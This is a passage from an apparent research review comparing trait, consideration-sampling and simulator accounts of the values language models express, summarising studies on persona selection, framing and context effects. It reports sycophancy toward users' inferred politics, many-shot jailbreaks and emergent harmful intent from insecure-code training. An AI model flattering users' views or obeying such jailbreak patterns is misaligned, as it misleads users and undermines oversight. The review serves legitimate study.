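Wasson and colleagues call the average ranking an artefact. A trait theorist would reply that averaging is supposed to remove noise, and that no single noisy set has to match the true ranking. The agreement between four models from different companies is weaker support for this reply than it seems, because the models may have agreed about the stories without sharing a ranking of the principles. People had rated the physical care stories as more severe than the loyalty stories at every level. A better test would be to split the data in half, with different stories in each half, and check whether the two average rankings match.

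### Do ratings, choices and free text agree?

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) compared three ways of measuring values on the same 5,144 situations, so differences in topic could not explain any disagreement between the measures. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices.

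All 17 configurations tended to choose the response they had rated higher. The typical configuration did so about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, and ten passed every statistical check. So there is some stable preference, but it doesn't explain many individual choices.

The researchers also scored the answers for Schwartz's ten values and compared how each method ranked them:

| Methods compared | Typical correlation between value rankings |
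|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |
| Standard questionnaire and free text | 0.04 |

In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight comparisons. The answer GLM-4.7 wrote itself was mainly about legal options and safety.

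Some of the disagreement comes from scoring the free text. One automated scorer found no values in almost half the answers, while another found several in nearly every one. No configuration met the researchers' standard for reliable coverage on all four sets of situations, so the lower correlations are rough estimates.

Models were much more consistent about their own answers. When Chetvergov and colleagues later asked them to choose between an answer they had written and the prewritten responses, all 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own. This could reflect a stable value or just a preference for text in their own style.

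Other comparisons find that results depend on how values are measured. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured values from the probability of an option's label, the probability of the full answer and the text the model wrote. All three methods were sensitive to changes in the prompt and options, and the measured values correlated only weakly with the actions the models favoured in everyday scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well a model's stated preferences match its choices also depends on whether it can give a neutral answer.

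### Could a stable tendency be this noisy?

None of this rules out traits, because a stable tendency can coexist with a lot of noise. The Thurstonian formula even predicts where the failures should occur. Suppose each outcome again has a variance of 1, and a change in wording takes 0.5 off the difference between the two mean utilities:

| Original difference in means | Chance of choosing the better outcome | After the change in wording |
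|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 39% |

The wording barely affects the choice between outcomes that are far apart, but it reverses the majority choice between close ones. A model could therefore have a reliable broad ordering, such as preferring less poverty to a kayak, but no reliable ranking of similar outcomes.

Results from chat conversations are consistent with this. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher who signs as Tim ranked the values that models expressed in answers to 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. The rankings correctly predicted 88.1% of held-out comparisons for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini (guessing would give 50%). In a small test with longer conversations, the models usually favoured the same value when the gap between the two was large. Some models may have more trait-like values than others.

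The ladder experiment is harder to explain this way. When a model compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Even if every mistake involved neighbouring steps, the models would have got about 90% of those pairs right. So the steps were not close in the sense the reply requires, yet their order often did not hold when the model compared each one with an unrelated statement. Perhaps the difference is obvious between two versions of the same sentence, while an unrelated statement brings in other reasons. A Thurstonian model can allow for this by letting the errors for similar outcomes be correlated, but the version in *Utility Engineering* assumes they are independent.

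Trait accounts can also accommodate framing effects by adding a term for the prompt's influence. Tim's ranking includes such a term for questions worded to favour one value. However, the term is fitted to the answers, and trait accounts provide no way to predict the direction or size of a new wording's effect.

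## What do simulator accounts say, and where do the three accounts disagree?

Under simulator accounts, one can predict the effect of a new wording by working out what kind of speaker the prompt suggests and what that speaker would say. A prompt that reads like a safety team's memo should get the answer a safety team would give, even if the memo gives no reason to remove anything.

### From simulators to a default assistant

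The pseudonymous writer Janus set out the simulator account in *Simulators* (2022), an essay about models trained to predict text. People with conflicting goals wrote that text, so a model that predicts it well must be able to continue an argument for any side. Janus separates the simulator, the learned rule for producing the next words, from the characters that appear when the rule runs, and attributes values only to the characters. Janus compares the model to a politician without convictions, who can argue persuasively for a hard line and then just as well for the opposite.

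Janus thinks the evidence doesn't require us to assume an actor behind the characters who wants to play them well. An agent that cared about accurate prediction would try to make text easier to predict, but pretraining gives no incentive for that, because the model doesn't generate text at that stage. The argument is weaker for current assistants, because developers score text the model wrote during post-training.

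Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. In their view, a chatbot doesn't commit to one character in advance. At each point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

Their example is the game of 20 questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model that hasn't written an object down has not settled on one. If the other player gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits everything said before. The values a model expresses could work the same way. If a conversation fits both a safety officer and a columnist, a regenerated answer could come from either.

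Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a later shift towards treating one helpful assistant character as the default. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the fullest statement of this view. In this account, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Post-training then acts as evidence about which version is correct. When developers train the model to give a certain response, versions of the Assistant that would have given it become more probable. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further.

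Some of the best evidence for simulator accounts comes from training whose effects spread beyond the trained task. Models trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it went on to express a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts requested insecure code. Since the code was the same, the model seems to have learned something about the speaker from the circumstances. A programmer who gives users insecure code is probably malicious, unless they asked for it and the programmer is only following instructions. This shows that training can change a persona, but it is less direct evidence that a few words in a prompt can.

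Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, doubt that prompts still have much of this power after post-training. They argue that base models adopt a personality to suit the context, whereas post-trained models keep largely the same personality and the context changes other things, such as the speaker's goals. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions gave much higher probability to their own dialogue than to human dialogue, while the base models gave the two almost equal probability. This result is consistent with a single dominant voice, although a model can keep the same voice while changing its verdict on a post.

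### How does the context choose a persona?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model can answer as a safety officer or as a newspaper columnist. With a plain prompt about the post, the officer has a probability of 30%. The phrase "unsafe for people" turns up in 8% of the texts officers write on such matters and in 2% of those columnists write. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two rates:

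$$\frac{P(\text{officer} \mid \text{phrase})}{P(\text{columnist} \mid \text{phrase})} = \frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.08}{0.02} = \frac{12}{7}$$

The phrase therefore raises the officer's probability to 12/19, or 63%. If officers recommend removal 90% of the time and columnists 20% of the time, the chance of "remove" goes from

$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 41\%$$

to

$$0.63 \times 0.90 + 0.37 \times 0.20 = 64\%$$

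Neither character has changed their mind, and the phrase did not need to give a reason. A ticket number at the top of the page would have the same effect if officers used ticket numbers four times as often as columnists. The chance of "remove" can't go above the officer's 90%, however many such cues the prompt contains.

Post-training changes the starting odds. Suppose the Assistant has a probability of 99% and the columnist 1%, and each cue is four times as likely to come from the columnist as from the Assistant. One cue lowers the Assistant's probability to 96%, three to 61%, and five to 9%. A model could therefore seem to have a fixed personality under ordinary changes of wording but lose it quickly as cues accumulate, which would partly reconcile Kang and colleagues with Marks and colleagues. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way, where a prompt shows an assistant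 obeying one harmful request after another until the model obeys a new one.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a formula of this kind in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They gave a small Llama model up to 128 examples of a character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, answering yes or no when asked whether it would make a given statement. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the character would. As the number of examples grew, this probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off.

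Their formula compares the target persona with all other behaviour and assumes that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. It treats activation steering, in which researchers directly alter the model's internal activity, as a change to the starting odds. On held-out data, its predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98. This correlation is impressive, but the held-out cases were new steering strengths for the same five personas, so the formula was estimating values between points it had already been fitted to.

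Bigelow and colleagues also applied their approach to a task with no persona in it, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news. So the mathematics describes learning a pattern from examples, whether or not the pattern is a character. The consideration-sampling account still explains little about these experiments, because the examples contained answers to other questions but no arguments about the next one.

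### What does the persona add to the model's default?

If the persona shapes the answer, removing it should change what the model does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* with 40 stories, half recent English short stories and half unpublished Chinese drama scripts. They stopped each story somewhat past the middle and had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. Each character had a profile covering personality, relationships and goals.

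The replays produced 3,846 decisions with consequences for the story. For each one, the researchers ran the model again without the profile, keeping only the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far. A judge model placed the actions taken with and without the profile on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross a line (for example, by force or deception). The judge also read the profile, without seeing what the character had done, and named the step or steps the profile called for. The main results cover 2,824 decisions by characters whose interview answers during the story stayed true to their profiles.

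In about three-quarters of these decisions, the model without the profile already acted as forcefully as the profile required. The profile moved the action to a different step that suited the character in 16 to 18% of decisions for five of the models and 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the profile and the model's default differed, the character followed the profile 54 to 68% of the time in those five models and 36% in Gemini.

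The models also tended to hold back. When a profile called for a transgressive act, the character did something milder 20% of the time. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. One villain confirmed in every interview that she put her own supremacy above moral restraint, then backed down when her profile called for force. The model also backed down without her profile. In general, how well a character described its traits was almost unrelated to how often its profile changed its decisions.

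Zhang and colleagues write the chance of an action $a$ as a product of two factors:

$$P(a) \propto C(a) \times W(a)$$

$C(a)$ is how well the action fits the persona at that point in the story, and $W(a)$ is the model's own tendency to produce it. If $C$ is three times as high for a threat as for waiting, but $W$ is twice as high for waiting as for a threat, the odds of a threat are three to two. The character then threatens 60% of the time, rather than the 75% that $C$ alone would give.

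The three-quarters figure probably overstates the model's own contribution. The prompt still contained earlier scenes that the character had played with its profile, and a model can infer a personality from past behavior. When GPT-5.5 replayed whole stories without profiles, it inferred the characters at first but lost them as the text grew. The scale also measures only how hard a character pushes, whatever the cause, so a profile that changed a character's values but not their boldness would appear to have no effect.

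The shared caution is harder to explain away. A trait theorist would call it a stable disposition of the models. A simulator theorist could reply that it belongs to the Assistant persona, which stays partly active even when the model plays other characters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes a similar structure, in which all contexts share a default persona that continues to influence the more specific ones.

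In a small experiment by Marks and colleagues, a preference affected what a model wrote outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose its next task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. This looks like a trait that post-training gave to the whole model. But the model could also have been writing a story in which such an Assistant gets its way, and Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles the matter.

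### Can more than one account be true?

A persona may determine which considerations come up. If $z$ is the persona, $x$ the prompt and $S$ the set of considerations, then

$$P(S \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(S \mid z, x)$$

Simulator accounts supply the part of the consideration-sampling formula that depends on salience. Suppose the model answers as either a safety officer, who thinks of harm 80% of the time, or a columnist, who thinks of it 30% of the time. If the phrase "unsafe for people" raises the officer's probability from 30% to 63%, harm comes up 62% of the time instead of 45%. The phrase has both changed the likely speaker and made harm more salient, but a researcher who recorded only the voice or only the reasons would find just one of these effects.

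To test whether salience has its own effect, researchers would have to hold the persona fixed and see whether the wording still changes which reasons come up. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) assume in *R²A* that a description of a persona affects the response only by changing which persona the model adopts. This assumption is convenient but probably too strong for questions of value, because a description that mentions a character's work on child safety also names child safety as a consideration.

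The persona selection model could predict the behaviour that Zaller and Feldman described. Under this model, we ask what the Assistant would do and expect it to resemble a person in many ways. If people answer from whatever is on their minds, a faithful simulation of a person should do so too. This makes the two accounts easy to combine, but it also lets a simulator theorist explain almost any framing effect after the fact. Researchers therefore need to measure the persona, like the considerations, independently of the answer, for example by using the internal representations of character traits found in interpretability research.

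In this picture, a trait can be the average of many samples. In the Bayes example, the model recommends removal 41% of the time with the plain wording and 64% of the time with the phrase. Its "trait" would be a 53% tendency to recommend removal over an equal mix of the two prompts, or 43% if nine in ten prompts used the plain wording. This average is real and may be useful, but it describes the model together with a set of prompts. Trait accounts make the stronger claim that something in the model stays fixed when the prompts change.

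The other possibility is that each persona has its own traits. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between pairs of tasks and fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did with outcomes. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's internal activity, using only the default Assistant, and tested it on other personas.

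An evil persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's, at −0.15. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions for the evil persona should have correlated negatively with that persona's utilities. They correlated positively, at 0.24. This correlation is weak, but the probe also predicted every other tested persona's utilities better than the Assistant's utilities did.

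Steering had a much larger effect. In one of the models, adding the probe's direction to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other could make the model choose the first task about 95% of the time. Reversing the direction reduced this to about 5%. Both figures are averages over six personas. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that stayed the same across all six. The personas seem to share some of the mechanism for rating options but differ in what they rate highly, so a utility measured with a plain prompt may belong to the Assistant persona rather than the model as a whole.

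### What would tell the accounts apart?

The three accounts' predictions can overlap when the accounts are combined, so a useful comparison needs a strict version of each. In these versions, wording affects answers only by making considerations salient, only by adding error to a stable value, or only by changing which character is likely to be speaking. The comparison also assumes that any reasons in the prompt are familiar ones that give the model no new information.

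The prompts still need some care. "Safety officer" is a poor persona cue because it brings harm to mind. A writing style or document format with no obvious link to the issue would be better. A reason can also suggest a persona, since someone who raises free speech unprompted sounds like a certain kind of person. Researchers could attribute the same reason to several different speakers and check whether its effect stays the same.

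Researchers could test the effect of balanced reasons by starting with a prompt that sounds like a safety memo and mentions only harm, then adding an equally strong point about free speech in the same official tone. If salience caused the original shift, the answers should move back towards those given to the plainly worded prompt. If the tone caused it by suggesting a safety officer, most of the shift should remain.

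Issues where most considerations favor one side could also distinguish the accounts. Changing which considerations are salient should have little effect on answers about these issues, but a persona cue could still lead the model to answer as a character who firmly holds the opposite view.

Repeated sampling is most informative when each conversation contains two unrelated questions, such as whether to remove a post and whether a school should ban phones. Suppose that a strict character chooses the restriction 90% of the time, a lenient one chooses it 10% of the time, and the prompt makes the two characters equally likely. The two answers should then both favor restriction or both oppose it in 82% of conversations, compared with 50% if they were independent. This holds even if the model hasn't settled on a character beforehand, because once it has chosen one restriction, that answer makes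 the strict character 90% likely. Answers from separate conversations would show no such link, because nothing carries over between them.

A dagger (†) in the table marks a cell where two accounts make the same prediction. Most tests distinguish the simulator account from the other two. Only two tests distinguish the considerations account from the trait account: the test of one-sided reasons and the test of the reasons that accompany repeated answers to one question.

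| Test | Consideration-sampling account | Trait account | Simulator account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona cue that supplies no reasons | Little change † | Little change † | Answers shift towards what that character would say |
| One-sided reasons with no persona cue | Answers shift towards that side | Little change † | Little change † |
| Balanced reasons in a prompt with a slanted tone | Answers close to those for the plain wording † | Answers close to those for the plain wording † | The shift remains while the tone suggests the same character |
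| Lopsided against divided issues | Larger shifts on divided issues † | Larger shifts on divided issues † | Larger shifts where the likely characters disagree, even on issues that are lopsided for the Assistant |
| Spread to unrelated values | None † | None † | Other answers shift towards the character's views |
| Repeated sampling of one question | Different answers come with different reasons | Answers vary at random around a stable value | Different answers come from different characters |
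| Repeated sampling of two unrelated questions in one conversation | The two answers vary independently † | The two answers vary independently † | The two answers tend to suit the same character |

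## When do wording and task change the values a model expresses?

Few experiments have varied reasons and persona cues separately, but many have changed part of a prompt and recorded what happened to the answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, compared nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families with what survey researchers know about people. They took multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and changed them in five ways that affect people's answers:

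- inviting agreement, as in "Wouldn't you agree that..."
- asking about forbidding something instead of not allowing it
- reversing the order of the options
- adding a "don't know" option
- adding a middle option to the scale

They also made three changes that people can usually ignore: mistyping a few letters, swapping letters within words, and scrambling the middle of words. Each model answered each version 50 times.

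No model reproduced all five human patterns, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to misspellings. The Llama 2 models trained with RLHF reacted less to the five survey changes than their base models did, but more to the misspellings.

Most of this has little bearing on the consideration-sampling account, because a "don't know" option or a typo gives no reason to take a side. But Tjuatja and colleagues also tested something the account does predict. People who are less sure of their opinions react more to changes in wording, so they checked whether the same was true of models. They measured a model's uncertainty about a question as

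$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that went to option $i$, and $n$ is the number of options. $H$ is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly. On a two-option question, a 90–10 split scores 0.47.

If answers come from a sample of considerations, questions with a high $H$ should shift the most. Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relationship across the nine models, although weak positive correlations were more common in those trained with RLHF. This is only weak evidence against the account, because $H$ is a poor measure of how divided a model is on an issue when the model strongly prefers particular letters. For example, a model that always picks option A has an $H$ of 0, but its answer changes completely when the options swap places.

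These models are now several generations old. Newer ones answer more consistently under superficial changes to a prompt, as Mazeika and colleagues found when they altered punctuation and capitalization. Recent studies have mostly tested changes that carry some meaning.

### Loaded terms and built-in premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three were closed: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

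One experiment paired statements that described the same policy in the vocabulary of opposing sides. In one pair, the UK should give military assistance either to "the Ukrainian government" after Russia's "unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime" after Russia's "special military operation". Another experiment used statements with different political premises, such as the claim that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages. The models rated their agreement from 1 to 5 or answered related questions in up to 50 words. Three of the open-weight models also scored all the written answers on the same scale.

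The table shows how far answers differed between the two sides' versions, in points on the five-point scale. Every difference was in the direction of the wording.

| Models | Loaded terms, ratings | Loaded terms, free text | Premises, ratings | Premises, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.37 to 1.26 | 1.02 to 2.21 |
| Three closed | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.25 to 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

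Averaged over all ten models and both formats, loaded terms made a difference of 0.74 points and premises 1.14.

Sometimes the loaded terms reversed the model's position, moving its answer from one side of the midpoint to the other. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models (24.0% with ratings and 9.8% in free text). The closed models averaged 4.2% but differed widely. With ratings, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while the other two did so in at most 0.9%. Neutral paraphrases weren't tested for comparison, so some of these reversals could have happened with any rewording. That can't explain the average shifts, though, because there is no reason to expect neutral paraphrases to move answers consistently towards one side.

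Loaded terms may affect a model's answer by adding a reason or by indicating what the user believes. "Unprovoked invasion" seems to do both. If nobody provoked the invasion, that is a reason to help the victim, and someone who describes it that way probably supports Ukraine. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their paired terms can carry different assumptions, so their experiment shows that political wording matters but cannot separate these two explanations.

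The premises contain reasons, but their effects are harder to interpret as changes in values. In the rating task, the models judged two separate claims, and someone can consistently believe both that immigrants are net taxpayers and that immigration lowers some wages. The open-weight models gave the claims on one side an average agreement of 4.29 and those on the other side 2.47. Reversing the second score, so that disagreement counts as support for the first side, gives 3.53, which is 0.76 below the first score. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could exist even if the model's view of immigration policy never changed.

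The free-text version has a similar problem. Its questions were *how* immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive, or *how* immigration depresses wages. A direct answer to either question will seem to accept the premise, which may be why premises had their largest effects in free text. A better test would state the premise first and then ask every model the same policy question.

### Leading questions

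Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) separated the premise from the question in *Framing QA*, but they used factual tasks instead of questions of value. They gave nine open models (3.8 to 70 billion parameters) short cases from law, finance and medicine. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain and asks how to file the claim. The correct category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer".

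They introduced bias at three levels. At the *root* level, the question suggests an answer, for example by asking whether this is a consumer question. At the *propositional* level, a premise suggests an answer but the question is neutral. At the *global* level, both the premise and the question suggest an answer. The table gives the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions when the bias pointed to a wrong answer. On neutral questions, the models scored 55 to 62%.

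| Level | Adds a reason? | Suggests an answer? | Accuracy across the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | No | Yes | 28 to 61% |
| Propositional | Yes | No | 67 to 85% |
| Global | Yes | Yes | 35 to 59% |

The leading question caused almost all of the drop in accuracy. A misleading premise should also lower accuracy, but every model did better with the premise alone (middle row) than on the neutral questions. Adding a misleading premise to a leading question also raised accuracy slightly in eight of the nine models. Perhaps the premises, which drew on facts in the case, made the models attend more closely to it. Whatever the cause, the premises were poor examples of persuasive reasons, so these results don't establish that models are influenced more by what the user seems to believe than by reasons.

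A leading question can also change a model's answer without the model inferring anything about the user, if the model tends to pick whichever option the question names. So the results show that a suggestion can change answers even when it gives no reason, but they don't show that the model is trying to agree with anyone.

Larger models were usually harder to mislead. When a question suggested a wrong answer, the smaller Llama model was 34% accurate and the larger one 61%, while the smallest Gemma model was 29% accurate and the largest 48%. We shouldn't assume that larger models' expressed values are also harder to sway. More legal knowledge helps a model reject a wrong answer about law, but there may be no comparable fact that settles whether a country should admit more immigrants.

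### Is the model deferring to the user?

The simplest test for deference is to tell the model who is asking without giving it any reasons. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. In one condition, the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

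Adding this sentence reduced the share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats from 70–77% to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. An introduction from an academic researcher changed that share by no more than 5 points, so the models were not reacting to just any introduction.

When the user was a progressive Democrat, the figure rose to between 85 and 93%. On a finer measure, the answers shifted eight times as far for the conservative user as for the progressive one. One explanation is that the models already assumed a left-leaning user. Törnberg and Schimmel asked them which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" on 30 of the most partisan questions. When the user's identity wasn't stated, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive user and 19% for the conservative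 one.

Törnberg and Schimmel point out that a model's report about what a user wants may not reflect what produced its answer. They also note that the models with the strongest left lean shifted right the most, and take this as a sign of accommodation. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if all the models end up in roughly the same place for a conservative user, those that started further left must have moved further, whatever the reason.

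*Framing the Narrative* found a similar effect with user biographies. The survey question stayed the same, but a sentence or two before it gave the user's race, gender, age, education and political ideology. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models with biography data, and by 0.61 and 0.68 points for the two closed models. Race, gender, age and education barely changed the answers.

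These results are a problem for the strict version of the consideration-sampling account, because "I am conservative" is not a reason to oppose gun control. A defender could plausibly reply that the word "conservative" makes conservative arguments salient, but researchers would have to find those arguments in the model's output or internal activity. They could also test the reply with a prompt that describes the user's neighbour, rather than the user, as a conservative Republican. This should make conservative arguments about as salient, but a tendency to please the user should affect the answer much less.

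#### Arguments and identities

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the user's identity and opinion separately. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items, each written to contain evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. Some prompts described the user's political type, using Pew Research Center profiles. In others, the user argued for one side without revealing anything about themselves. A panel of three language models scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

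The user's argument could use only evidence from the news item, so it added no new facts. It could still make one side's evidence more salient, as the consideration-sampling account requires. But it also revealed the user's opinion, so a shift could also be deference to the user. The identity condition included no argument, so a shift there looks more like deference to a stereotype.

Fu and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to opinions did not necessarily predict its sensitivity to identities. If opinions and identities affected answers only by leading the model to guess what the user wanted to hear, we would expect the same models to be sensitive to both.

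*Framing the Narrative* reports a similar mismatch. Among the open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 27B had the smallest response to loaded terms in its ratings (0.51 points) but the largest difference between liberal and conservative users (1.48). Command A responded more than twice as strongly to loaded terms (1.19) but had the smallest difference between users (0.83). So loaded wording probably does something besides reveal the user's politics. Alternatively, Qwen may defer just as readily but need an explicit label, because it doesn't recognize the politics of a phrase like "Kiev regime".

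When the user gave both an identity and an opinion, the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. This could mean that the two cues overlap, since an identity adds little once an opinion has revealed the user's side. But independent effects can also combine this way on any scale with a maximum. Suppose a model supports a policy half the time, and each cue multiplies the odds of support by four. Either cue alone raises support from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points. Together they raise it to 94%, a gain of 44 points instead of 60.

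Fu and colleagues also told five of the models to play a political character themselves. This changed where their answers started, but had a limited effect on how far the user could move them. That result would be hard to reconcile with a strict simulator account. If the user's views matter because they change which character the model is playing, they should matter much less when the model is explicitly told which character to play. The tendency to move towards the user's views seems to persist across characters, a bit like the caution that the characters in *ANIMASK* shared.

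### The same choice in a different task

A user's request can also change the context without revealing any political view. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model makes the same choices when writing a news article as when writing a Reddit post. They use "deployment context" to mean the task the model is doing when it makes a choice.

In two experiments, five models made over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts used five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog (vlog) script, and a neutral version that named no format. A line at the top of the prompt named the task, and another after the options instructed the model to carry it out and state its choice. The models could write up to 768 tokens before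 answering.

#### Ranking countries

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy, were more objective. Every pair of countries appeared in both orders, with 20 repeats in each context.

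For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether each pair of contexts produced different choices. The difference was statistically significant in 37% of these comparisons. To find out how much of this was noise, they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased instructions (such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one) and at different temperatures.

| What changed, for Llama 3.3 70B | Significant comparisons |
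|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of comparisons should pass this test by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect on which countries the model preferred. Chance could also explain the paraphrasing result. A second test, which corrected for the number of comparisons, still found differences in 8.9% of cases for paraphrasing and 35.6% for context, so paraphrasing seems to have a small effect, much smaller than that of context.

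All five models ranked countries in the Global South (broadly, poorer countries) higher in vlog scripts than they did on average, and countries in the Global North higher in the neutral context. On subjective questions, Llama 3.3 70B placed northern countries an average of 2.7 places above southern ones in the neutral context, but only 0.7 places above them in vlog scripts. Auditors who used only the neutral prompt would find a fairly strong northern bias and miss how much it depends on the task.

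#### Trading lives against money

The second experiment used Mazeika and colleagues' method for inferring utilities. Its 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, AI systems gaining power, the model's own survival, and world events such as nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each context, with "no change" fixed at zero.

The overall order of the outcomes was very stable across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. For example, a model that prefers curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war in a school essay also does so on Reddit. Still, 60.8% of individual outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

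Exchange rates were much less stable. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities. Suppose that preventing a death has a utility of 3 and receiving \$1 million has a utility of 1, so the exchange rate is 3. If another context lowers the utility of the money to 0.5, the exchange rate doubles to 6, although the model still prefers preventing the death.

For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the highest exchange rate across the five contexts by the lowest. The median ratio averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for the smaller Llama model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

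Some of that 2.47-fold variation is probably estimation error. The ratio divides the largest of five noisy estimates by the smallest, so it will nearly always exceed 1 even if nothing real has changed, and it can become enormous when one of the utilities is close to zero. The tests of paraphrasing and temperature covered only the country rankings, so they don't show how much noise to expect here. The exchange rate between human lives and large sums of money is more reliable because it avoids dividing by utilities near zero, and it still varied 1.89-fold at the median.

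Small changes in ranking can matter when the outcomes are serious. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only one of these formats could misrepresent the model's priorities.

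### Why would a Reddit post change a preference?

The instruction to write a Reddit post suggests a style, an audience and perhaps a kind of writer, but it contains no argument about Brazil or Switzerland. In the strict versions of the accounts, only the simulator account predicts a substantial shift from a cue like this. The consideration-sampling account can explain the shift if the task determines which reasons come up. A vlogger choosing the country with better vibes might think of beaches and street food, while a journalist might think of public services. But this explanation relies partly on the simulator account, because the reasons depend on the kind of writer being simulated.

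The results also give trait accounts some support. The correlation of 0.96 suggests a stable broad ordering, and most changes were among outcomes that a trait account would expect to rank close together. World events, which included both nuclear war and a disarmament treaty, had the fewest significant shifts in rank (7% of comparisons). Animal welfare, which included more similar outcomes such as saving 100 cows and saving 100 dolphins, had the most (34%).

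#### Subjective questions

In the country experiment, 40% of comparisons were significant on the subjective questions and 31% on the objective ones. This fits the consideration-sampling account, since there are probably more competing reasons to weigh when judging which culture is more interesting than when judging where people live longer. But all three accounts can predict larger shifts on divided questions, so the finding doesn't favour this one over the other two.

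The pattern also fails for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had significant differences in 19 of 40 comparisons (48%) on subjective questions and 14 of 20 (70%) on objective ones. The figures for the other four models are 38% and 21%. Claude's shifts on objective questions may have been small, because very consistent answers make even slight changes easy to detect. On the two objective questions, the gap between northern and southern countries moved by an average of only 0.4 places across the five models.

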